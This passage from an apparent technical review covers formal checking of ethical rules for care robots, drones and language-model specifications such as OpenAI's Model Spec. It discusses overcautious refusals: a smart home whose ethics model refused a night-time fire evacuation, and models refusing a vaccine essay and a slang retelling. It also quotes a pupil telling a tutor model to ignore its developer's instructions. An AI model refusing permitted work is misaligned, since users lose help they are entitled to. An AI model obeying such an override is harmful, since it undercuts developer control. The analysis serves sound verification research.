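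The second rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help when help matters most. The rule's only measure is whether the person assents, so it treats silence the same as refusal. Calinescu and colleagues add a measure of whether the person is responsive and apply the ban only to responsive people who do not assent. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anybody answers.

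The two rules can still conflict under the shorter ban. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at 12:00 and the robot has not called by 12:01, when the user falls and refuses help. The ban lasts until 12:02, which is also the deadline for the call. This is a situational conflict under Feng and colleagues' definition, although the robot could have avoided it by calling as soon as the alarm sounded.

Repeated sensor readings would be worse. If the robot detects the person on the floor at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, and the person refuses each time, each detection starts a new ban on calling. If a smoke alarm also goes off at 12:00, the robot may not call at any time before its deadline.

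A fire is a reason to call even if the user refuses, and the length of the ban has little to do with that. Calinescu and colleagues seem to agree, since they describe the finished robot as giving the smoke alarm priority over the refusal. But the revised rules don't include this priority. Another exception to the second rule, for when the robot detects smoke, would add it and, together with the shorter ban, remove both remaining conflicts.

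### Checking rules in pairs

*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier tool, SLEECVAL. It translates each rule into a process algebra, a notation for processes that run side by side, and passes the result to a model checker called FDR. FDR runs two rules together and reports a conflict if they reach a state where neither lets anything useful happen.

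For example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 3 seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. The model checker returns a trace in which the user asks, the robot finds that the user is undressed, and three seconds pass. No further step is then possible, because the first rule requires the curtains to be opened before a fourth second passes and the second rule forbids opening them.

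SLEECVAL found four conflicts among the first nine rules for the dressing robot. In the later study by Getir Yaman and colleagues, it found three among 21 rules. The researchers traced these mainly to experts writing the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities, so better coordination might have prevented them.

SLEECVAL compares only two rules at a time, so it cannot detect that the signalling rule and the 20-minute rule together make the 30-minute rule redundant. It can also understate how serious a conflict is. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 10 minutes of a fall, call support immediately after a fall, and keep the curtains closed for 20 minutes after a support call. Comparing the two curtain rules shows that they conflict if a fall and a support call happen together. Only a check of all three rules shows that the conflict is inevitable after any fall, because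 every fall leads to a support call.

Long deadlines are also a problem for SLEECVAL, because the model checker has to step through each unit of time. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made all the deadlines in the 21 rules eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours. LEGOS-SLEEC represents times as numbers in a formula, so a longer deadline adds no steps.

The two tools also interpret some rules differently. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe two rules for a firefighting drone whose battery is critical. When a person is nearby and the temperature is 33°C, one rule requires the drone to fly home and the other requires it to sound an alarm. SLEECVAL reports a conflict because, in its semantics, a rule that mentions several responses forbids the ones it does not currently require. Feng and colleagues' definitions do not include this ban, so the drone could do both.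 This difference is one reason Feng and colleagues did not compare the two tools' results directly.

The process algebra has an advantage too, because the same framework can check whether a model of the robot obeys the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for ALMI in which the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall. The model checker returns a trace in which five minutes pass between the fall and the call, although the user agreed to the call and the limit was four minutes. The rules allow an earlier call, so the fault is in the design.

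### The 2024 evaluation

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 233 rules from nine projects. Besides ALMI and the dressing robot, the projects included a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage system and a program for checking data-processing agreements. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and then judged whether each reported problem was real.

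| Problem | Confirmed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Excessive restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

Checking each project took less than a minute on a laptop. The writers had already reviewed their rules by hand, which probably explains why no inevitable conflicts remained. The situational conflicts were harder to spot. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in the project. The number of exceptions was a poor predictor of these conflicts. The dressing robot's 31 rules contained 39 exceptions but only one situational conflict, while a system for keeping drivers attentive had three exceptions and eight conflicts.

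The people who wrote and judged the rules were co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from those who developed the method. The evaluation shows that the tool can find problems the rule writers had missed and then recognised as real, but not how many it missed, because nobody had an independent list of the conflicts in the rules.

Most of the repairs added a rule (60%) or refined an existing one (23%), as one would expect when more than half of the confirmed problems were insufficiencies. The writers added 20 rules for the self-driving car project alone. The Normative Requirements Repository's *AutoCar* page lists that project's requirements in ordinary language, with the ones corrected after the check in blue.

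### Helping people read the results

Some of the writers had trouble with the tool's output. For a situational conflict, the first version listed the value of every measure at every moment, even when the conflict depended on only two measures. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a new version that shows only the measures in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values. The new version also has an editor that completes names and marks mistakes as people type.

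A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions. Each resolved a situational conflict faster with the new one, and the average time fell by about 43%. But each person used the two versions on different projects, and some of the gain came from the editor, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the shorter output helped. For insufficiency, the new version lists existing rules that mention the same events as the concern. The participants found a list of three rules useful, but a list of nine was not much better than reading the whole set.

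SLEECVAL's output is a bare sequence of events and clock ticks, which is even harder for people without technical training to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that gives a language model this sequence, the rules and a description of the robot. The model then explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two repairs.

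Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each tried to repair two sets of four rules containing deliberate errors, with 25 minutes per set. Each group used the language model for one set and worked without it on the other, and the groups swapped sets between the two conditions. With the model, both groups repaired all four rules, one group in half the allotted time. Without it, each group repaired only two before time ran out. Some of the rules the model suggested had syntax errors.

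This division of labour is sensible because the model checker tests every repair, so users do not have to trust the language model's logic. But it tests only whether the conflict is gone. Deleting the rule that protects a user's privacy would pass that test, and so would adding a careful exception, so someone who understands the purpose of the rules has to choose between the suggestions.

### Withdrawn consent and patient monitoring

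*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. It studies a body sensor network, whose wearable sensors monitor a patient's vital signs to detect emergencies. The patient may consent to full or partial tracking and may change that decision at any time. Silva Junior and colleagues described the system's goals in a diagram, and their extension of LEGOS-SLEEC translated these goals into SLEEC rules.

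The tool then reported a situational conflict between two of them:

- when the system has switched to partial tracking, it does not track vital signs outdoors;
- when it starts the task of outdoor tracking, it must be carrying it out within 300 seconds.

If the patient withdraws consent after the task has started, the system has to stop the tracking that the second rule requires.

The rules may not express this conflict very well. The first rule has no time limit, and Feng and colleagues define a missing limit as zero. Under that definition, the system must not track the patient at the moment it switches to partial tracking, but could do so a second later. The conflict would then arise only if the switch came at the very end of the 300 seconds. A patient who withdraws consent presumably expects the change to last. The second rule could express that with an exception for patients who have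 not consented to outdoor tracking.

Silva Junior and colleagues say that both technical and non-technical people should help resolve such a conflict. In their trial, however, the participants were two experts in requirements engineering and the system's engineer. The engineer explained that turning off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them, and removed the restriction on outdoor tracking.

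The group's decision settled the conflict in favour of monitoring. A patient who withdraws consent to outdoor tracking is still tracked outdoors, although other people may no longer be able to tell whose data it is. That may be the right choice for someone at high risk of a heart attack, but no patient or doctor helped make it. The decision also relied on a claim about the equipment, and the conflict could disappear if engineers designed sensors that the system could switch off safely.

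Once the restriction is removed, a conflict check no longer finds a conflict over outdoor tracking, but an insufficiency check could still find the problem. If somebody recorded "the system tracks a patient outdoors after that patient has withdrawn consent" as a concern, the solver would return a trace in which this happens and the system breaks no rule.

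## Unmanned aircraft: searching possible behaviour for unavoidable violations

The solvers for care robots check rules without a model of the robot. Given three rules that forbid an unmanned aircraft to land among people, on a public road or near power lines, they would find the rules consistent, because the aircraft could land at an airport. But an aircraft that has lost its engine can reach only a few places, and landing at each of them may break a rule. Whether it can obey the rules depends on its remaining actions and its environment, so the checker needs a model of both.

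### An aircraft with nowhere to land

Suppose an aircraft has to deliver a parcel to an airport and can fly over a town or over farmland. Its engine may fail on either route. Over farmland, the aircraft could then glide to an open field, a field with power lines or a road. Over the town, it could reach only a road or a crowded park. The table lists the states of this small model and the moves between them.

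| State | Situation | Who decides | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready for take-off | Aircraft | 2 (town route) or 3 (farmland route) |
| 2 | Over the town | Environment | 7 (engine keeps running) or 4 (engine fails) |
| 3 | Over farmland | Environment | 7 (engine keeps running), 5 (engine fails, open field empty) or 6 (engine fails, people in the open field) |
| 4 | Gliding over the town | Aircraft | 8 (road or park) |
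| 5 | Gliding, open field empty | Aircraft | 7 (open field) or 8 (anywhere else) |
| 6 | Gliding, people in the open field | Aircraft | 8 (any of the three places) |
| 7 | Landed without breaking a rule | Nobody | Nothing |
| 8 | Landed and broke a rule | Nobody | Nothing |

In state 6, the aircraft can keep any two of its rules but not all three, like the program at the full shelter. The minimal core consists of the three rules and the fact that the aircraft must come down in one of three places.

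### The question in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes how the states of a system can follow one another. One version, alternating-time temporal logic, can also express what an agent is able to bring about. The question for the aircraft is whether this formula holds in state 1:

⟨⟨aircraft⟩⟩ G ¬violation

G means "always" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that the aircraft has a strategy that avoids every violation, whatever the environment does. A strategy is one choice for each situation where the aircraft has to decide.

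Simpler questions give misleading answers. If a user asks whether every possible sequence of events avoids a violation, the checker can return the sequence 1, 3, 5, 8, in which the aircraft lands on a road even though an empty field is within reach. This violation results from a bad choice rather than a conflict between rules. If the user asks whether some sequence avoids a violation, the answer is yes, because the engine may keep running.

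To test the formula, the model checker works backwards from state 8 and marks every state from which the aircraft cannot guarantee a landing without a violation. It marks a state where the aircraft chooses the next move only if every move leads to a marked state, but it marks a state where the environment chooses if at least one move does.

1. The checker marks state 8.
2. It marks states 4 and 6, where every choice leads to 8. State 5 stays unmarked because the aircraft can choose the empty field.
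3. It marks states 2 and 3, because an engine failure can lead from them to 4 or 6.
4. It marks state 1, because both routes lead to marked states.

The formula is therefore false. The counterexample has to cover both of the aircraft's choices. If the aircraft flies over the town, the engine fails, and if it flies over farmland, the engine fails while people are in the open field. A single sequence of events would not show whether the other route was safe.

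Suppose the farmer keeps people out of the open field. This removes the move from state 3 to state 6, so the checker no longer marks states 3 and 1. The aircraft can now guarantee compliance with the same rules by taking the farmland route. State 4 is still a situational conflict, but the aircraft never has to enter it.

If the model also let the aircraft stay on the ground, the formula would be trivially true, because the aircraft could not land badly without flying. The duty to deliver the parcel rules out this option, just as the requirement to flag somebody ruled out a program that flagged nobody in the COMPAS example.

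### Choosing the least serious violation

An aircraft in state 6 still has to land somewhere. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that ranks ethical principles and chooses the plan with the least serious violations. They proved that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes a prototype programmed in a language called Ethan.

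The aircraft normally follows plans that the researchers assume comply with the Rules of the Air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan has failed, it requests new ones from a route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles that plan might violate. Each principle has a rank for the current phase of flight, and a higher number means a more serious violation.

The agent compares plans by their most serious violations first. If the plans tie, it compares the next most serious, and so on. One violation of rank 4 is therefore worse than any number of violations of rank 3.

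In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three options:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule on low flying (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

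The field with people is the worst option because of its rank 5 violation. The other two tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, so the aircraft lands on the road.

The method considers only whether a plan might violate a principle, not how likely or how severe the violation would be. A tiny chance of hitting one person therefore counts as worse than almost certain damage to a power station. That tiny chance also counts as just as bad as flying into a crowd, if the two plans put no other principles at risk.

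### What the model checker tested

The researchers checked the prototype on a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three more plans:

- turning left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2);
- returning to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4);
- an emergency landing, which carries the same collision risk, might hit objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaks the 500-foot rule (rank 2).

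The agent turns left and, when that fails too, returns to base.

The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. It tested four properties, one for each principle. The property for collisions with aircraft is that the agent chooses a plan that risks such a collision only if every plan it has not yet tried does too. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

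These four properties do not fully establish that the agent picks the best plan. Suppose the agent chose the emergency landing instead of returning to base after the left turn failed. It would still pass all four checks, because the plan it rejected also risks a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that more properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

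Passing these checks also doesn't mean that the rules are compatible, since the agent passes even when all its plans break a rule. To look for conflicts, a user could check whether the agent always has an untried plan that breaks no rules. The checker would return the sequence in which the intruder approaches and the right turn fails, because each of the three remaining plans breaks a rule.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a check from the 2016 article that comes closer to this. An aircraft making an emergency landing has up to four options: an empty field, a field with people, a field with power lines and an empty road. The model checker tried every combination and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft used the road only when no empty field was available. Of the 15 combinations with at least one option, seven lack the empty field.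 In those seven, the aircraft cannot avoid a violation, and the check tests only whether it chooses correctly among the available options.

Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify actions within their model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then use temporal-logic queries to evaluate decisions. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), which reviews this work, they tried the method on an unmanned aircraft and also considered changing surroundings and several agents acting together.

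### Proving that an agent follows a ranking

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, use mathematical proof instead of searching through states. They distinguish moral rules, which describe good and bad states, from ethical rules, which put moral rules in order when they conflict. Their self-driving car has two moral rules:

- caution: on ice, the car drives at no more than 30 km/h;
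- respect for other drivers: on a motorway, it drives at no less than 80 km/h.

No speed satisfies both rules on an icy motorway. An ethical rule might always put caution first, or do so only in case of surgery and otherwise put respect for other drivers first. Mermet and Simon turn such an order into conditions that the car must satisfy at all times:

1. When the higher rule applies, the car obeys it.
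2. When the higher rule does not apply, the car obeys the lower one.
3. When both apply and some value satisfies both, the car chooses such a value.

With caution first, the car must drive no faster than 30 km/h on ice and no slower than 80 km/h on a motorway without ice. The third condition has no effect here. It matters in another example, where an agent that would rather lie than hurt anyone has to explain why it cannot attend a meeting. If the real reason is a date with the organiser's wife, the agent must give a different one. If the agent is ill, it must tell the truth, because that answer satisfies both rules.

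A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to derive the conditions from a formal description of the agent's behaviour. One proof can cover infinitely many speeds, whereas a model checker that checks states one by one would have to divide them into a finite number of cases. But if the prover finds no proof, the user can't tell whether the agent breaks a condition or the prover has missed a valid proof. A model checker would return a counterexample if the agent broke a condition.

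The new conditions are consistent, but a real car might still be unable to meet them. If ice forms while it is driving at 100 km/h, it cannot slow to 30 km/h instantly. The prover would be unable to derive the first condition from a realistic description of the car, and the designer would have to work out why.

Mermet and Simon's method also handles only rules that limit each variable separately. It could not handle a rule that lowered the speed limit on ice as the car turned more sharply. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, connect the moral rules to values such as prudence but take the order of priority as given.

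### What a learning agent ought to do

Some agents learn their behaviour from numerical rewards instead of following a written program. By the definition in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), such an agent ought to ensure *A* if every optimal policy guarantees *A*. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward.

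The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in strong wind. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses one everywhere else. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The fastest route crosses a children's playground, which the designers want it to avoid with a probability of at least 75%.

To check whether the drone has this obligation, the algorithm finds an optimal policy and removes every move the policy does not use. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the drone will avoid the playground. This probability is close to zero, so the drone does not have the obligation its designers wanted.

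Obligations defined this way cannot contradict each other, for much the same reason as in standard deontic logic, with optimal policies in place of acceptable worlds. Every optimal policy guarantees everything the agent ought to ensure, so the agent can fulfil all its obligations by following any of them. A user who searched the obligations for conflicts would find none, because whoever set the rewards has already settled any conflict between values. Suppose, ignoring the wind, that the route over the playground takes five moves and the detour takes nine. With a penalty of one point per move, the detour loses the drone four more points. The drone therefore ought to cross the playground if the designer sets the penalty for crossing at three points, and avoid it if the penalty is five.

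The definition also turns side effects into obligations. Because the drone's optimal policy almost always crosses the playground, the definition implies that the drone ought to cross it with a probability of at least 75%, which few people would call an ethical obligation. The algorithm also mishandles ties. If one optimal policy crosses the playground and another avoids it, the definition makes neither crossing nor avoiding it obligatory, but the algorithm keeps only one policy and reports whatever that policy guarantees as an obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that a user could change the algorithm to check all the optimal policies.

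The conflict reappears when the designers compare the obligation they want with the policy that the rewards produce. A second algorithm changes the policy without changing the rewards. It adjusts the policy to raise the probability of avoiding the playground when that probability is below 75%, and to raise the expected reward otherwise. This reduced the expected reward from 142 to almost 120. A version that gave both aims equal weight at every step almost always avoided the playground, but its expected reward was slightly below 110.

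No policy can keep the drone out of the playground with a probability above 99.8%, because the wind may blow it there. A rule that the drone must never enter the playground is logically consistent, but no policy can guarantee that this drone will comply.

### Exceptions, newer rules and commitments

Ranking is one way to settle a conflict between rules. Lawyers also let the more specific rule prevail, or the newer one, or the one from the higher authority. Logicians call a rule defeasible if it holds until something overrides it. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) proves that a logic of such rules resolves several kinds of conflict. For example, if somebody says "you must help cook on Monday" and later "you cannot help cook in the morning", the later statement prevails on Monday morning.

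That makes sense when one person has changed their mind. But for an aircraft, it could let an operator's latest order override an older safety rule, so a designer would also need to take authority into account.

Olson and colleagues also argue that some apparent conflicts are not real. A duty to cook does not imply a duty to help somebody else cook, because there are other ways to fulfil it, so the duty does not conflict with a statement that helping is optional. By the same reasoning, "land now" and "do not land on a road" do not conflict as long as the aircraft can land somewhere else. Whether it can depends on the aircraft and its surroundings, so it cannot be determined from the rules alone.

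*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) treats rules as arguments that attack one another. Each rule is a point in a diagram, with lines between rules that conflict. An algorithm colours the points so that conflicting rules never share a colour. It then uses the colour groups to choose which rules to keep, according to a policy such as preferring the more important ones. In a more advanced version, one rule can limit another without removing it.

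This method would not help in state 6 because each line joins only two rules. No two of the three landing rules conflict there, so the diagram has no lines and the algorithm keeps all three, which leaves the aircraft with nowhere to land.

A system can also settle conflicts while operating. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle. In its example, the user tells the vehicle to rescue John, but other people also need help and some areas are hazardous. One design avoids the hazards and picks up other victims whenever this improves a score. It turns aside to rescue Sheila and misses John's deadline. The score covers only the situation immediately after Sheila's pick-up, so it leaves out the later consequences for John.

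Another design, called "dutiful", gives priority to its existing commitment to rescue John and turns aside for another rescue only if it can still reach him in time. It rescues John first and then Max, who is also waiting. This priority could be controversial, because the dutiful design would still go to John even if the vehicle could save two other people only by abandoning him.

New exceptions can also introduce new conflicts. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) translate ethical rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which conclusions follow from which conditions. They then search everything reachable in the diagram for contradictions. For example, one rule might classify low fuel in bad weather as an emergency, and another might allow road landings in an emergency. A third rule forbidding road landings in bad weather with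 low fuel would contradict the first two combined.

### Too many states

Checking 54 states is easy, but Dennis and colleagues left open how well their method would scale. Twenty possible landing sites, each available or unavailable, would give more than a million combinations. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) also noted that model checkers at the time could not handle changing situations in real time.

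Engineers can reduce the problem by checking only the program that makes the high-level decisions and leaving out the details of flight control. They can also run the checks before take-off, but this helps only if the model includes what happens in flight. Mermet and Simon's proofs avoid listing states and divide the work into small, independent parts.

Larger searches are possible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Checking an obligation took between 21 and 25 seconds in the examples they list. Checking whether the agent had any strategy that would ensure a result took between 47 and 63 seconds. This is the same question as for the aircraft, but with probabilities added. Still, 50,000 states are far fewer than the combinations of twenty landing sites, so designers have to decide what to leave out.

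### Errors in the model

In another of the Ethan scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into runway lights, turn right towards a person, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The paper's text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the most serious violation, but the printed program lists the ranks in reverse order. With those ranks, an agent that followed the paper's ordering rule would head for the manned aircraft, and a model checker would still confirm that it obeyed its policy. The listing is presumably a misprint, since the researchers report that the agent turned left.

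One way to address such errors is to check the real program instead of a separate description of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF, the checker that Dennis and colleagues used, examines the code that the agent will run. This removes the risk of describing the program wrongly, but it does not correct wrong ranks or a sensor that reports a crowded field as empty.

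Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both whether the agent applies its ethical theory correctly and whether it does the right thing in situations where people agree on the answer. They illustrate the need for the second check with a smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire at night.

The home followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. Its designers had given people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity. At night, people needed the lights to see their way out, so the bad consequence was a means to the good one. The principle therefore ruled out the evacuation, although it would have allowed it during the day.

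Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem. At first the researchers could not agree on a repair, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights rather than a means to the evacuation. Checking that the home always evacuates people in a fire, day or night, tests for this problem directly.

### Disputed rankings

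A proof that an aircraft follows its ranking does not show that the ranking is right, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer. But people may not need to agree on a complete ranking. In the low-fuel scenario, landing on the road risks violating only principles that landing in the field with power lines also risks violating, so the road is better under any ranking. The choice between the road and the field with people depends only on whether harming people is worse than damaging infrastructure. A designer could run the same check with several proposed rankings and ask people to discuss only the situations where the results differ.

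*Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) describes a failing unmanned aircraft that can crash only into a small village or an outpost where its operator's relatives are. Both choices put people at risk, so the ranking method of Dennis and colleagues treats them as equal if no other principle is at stake. The operator may still disagree with the aircraft's choice, and may know who is at the outpost when the aircraft does not.

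Belloni and colleagues think there is no right way to manage such conflicts. They suggest delaying the decision, handing it to somebody else, giving up some goals or looking for more information, but a falling aircraft has little time for any of these. They also ask whether the aircraft should ever be able to take control from the operator. A model checker can show what difference this makes. If the model treats the operator as part of the environment, the formula for the aircraft is true only if the aircraft can avoid a violation whatever the operator orders. With ⟨⟨aircraft, operator⟩⟩, the formula is true if the two could avoid one by working together.

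## Language-model specifications: finding contradictions in written principles

Dennis and colleagues gave their aircraft a short, ranked list of principles. Companies that make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to cover far more situations, so they describe the behaviour they want in long prose documents called model specifications. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, covers bomb-making, political persuasion, unwanted side effects and questions about the tooth fairy. Many of its rules come with sample conversations that show an acceptable and an unacceptable reply.

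Developers use written specifications to train and test models, so a contradiction in the text can affect every model trained with it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text and that OpenAI wants the rules to be fully consistent with one another. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing how their models should prioritise principles and instructions, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

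Researchers have mostly tested whether models follow their specifications. *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite. Such tests can show that a model broke a rule, but not whether it could have followed all the rules at once.

### Levels of authority

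The Model Spec settles many conflicts by giving every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. The rule counts in the table come from *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which divides the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules.

| Level | Who can give instructions at this level | Rules in the Model Spec |
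|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | 190 |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or messages to the model | 15 |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model | 5 |
| User | People who talk to the model | 87 |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults that context alone can override | 108 |

Suppose a developer sets up a model as a maths tutor that gives hints but never full solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, so the model should keep giving hints.

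When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. This makes sense when a user has changed their mind, but it cannot settle a conflict between two sections of the Model Spec, because neither is a later message. The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, and in about a third of these both rules have the same level, so the ranking cannot settle a conflict between them.

OpenAI adds that when two root-level principles conflict, a model should default to inaction. Most root rules are prohibitions, which a model can't break by doing nothing. But the root level also includes a duty to try to prevent imminent harm, such as by warning a user on a video call who is working under unstable scaffolding. If a prohibition ever ruled out that warning, staying silent to obey it would violate the duty.

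OpenAI can also resolve conflicts by changing the levels. Until September 2025, the top level was called "Platform" and had the same authority as System. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company then renamed it "Root" and placed it above System. This settled any conflict between a Root rule and a System rule, even if nobody had noticed it.

### Stress-testing with difficult requests

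*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, October 2025) looked for faults in the Model Spec by studying how models respond when two values conflict. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers also generated versions in which the user already leans towards one of the two values. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests and concentrated on a varied subset of 300,000.

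Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated process then scored the twelve answers on each scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, or spread, of the scores. They used the larger of the two standard deviations for each request and counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

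For example, if five models score 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, the standard deviation is about 0.7. If they score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, it is about 1.8, because some models favour the value and others oppose it. If the standard deviation is 1.5, at least two models must be three or more points apart.

The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three language models read the whole document and judged each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two of them judged it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type.

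| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five OpenAI models pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues regard the last row as a sign of faults in the specification. If five models give very different answers and none complies, perhaps no answer can comply with the specification as written.

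### Why disagreement is indirect evidence

A single compliant answer shows that all the rules can be followed in that situation. In about 95% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the judges found at least one model's answer compliant. If they were right, a contradiction in the Model Spec cannot explain the disagreement in those scenarios. In the other 5%, the judges found that all five answers broke the rules, but a different answer might have complied.

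Most of the rise from 1.1% to 5.1% would be expected if the high-disagreement requests were simply harder, because failures of every kind were more common in those scenarios. At least one model failed in 23.9% of random scenarios and 82.1% of high-disagreement ones. Among the scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random ones (1.1 out of 23.9) and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones (5.1 out of 82.1).

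Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of their work that differences in training data and methods probably contributed to the disagreement. Xie and colleagues add that nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Model Spec each model was trained on. A fault in the specification can also go unnoticed if all the models respond to it in the same way. In one low-disagreement scenario, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict in this request between factual accuracy and a principle of presenting views from across the spectrum.

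The judges were another source of uncertainty. Any two of them agreed on about 72% of the answers on average. Since they flagged about 40% of the answers, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

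Some of the judges' disagreements reveal ambiguity in the Model Spec. One user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the Model Spec allows a model to push back, like a conscientious employee, when a request seems to be against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because the Model Spec lets users transform material they supply themselves. An editor could respond by adding an example. But ambiguity doesn't prove a contradiction, because an ambiguous rule may be easy to follow on either reading.

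The same distinction applies to one of Zhang and colleagues' main examples, an apparent contradiction between safety restrictions and the principle of assuming good intentions. Suppose someone requests information that could be dangerous but may be for legitimate research. Providing it seems to violate the restrictions, while refusing seems to violate the principle. In the October 2025 Model Spec, however, the encouragement to answer freely applies only outside the specific safety restrictions, so a model can follow both if it is clear whether a restriction covers the request. The text may not settle that question, which is a gap in the restrictions. Zhang and colleagues tested the April 2025 version, whose wording may have differed.

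### Auditing the text itself

Xie and colleagues' method, VeriSpec, looks for contradictions in the document without testing any model's behaviour. Each of the 405 rules has a condition under which it applies and a requirement that the model must then meet. Two rules are inconsistent if:

- they have the same level of authority;
- there is a possible situation in which both conditions hold;
- no reply in that situation can meet both requirements, even after taking account of the examples, exceptions and other guidance that help to interpret the rules.

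This is a situational conflict between two rules, and the situation is its witness.

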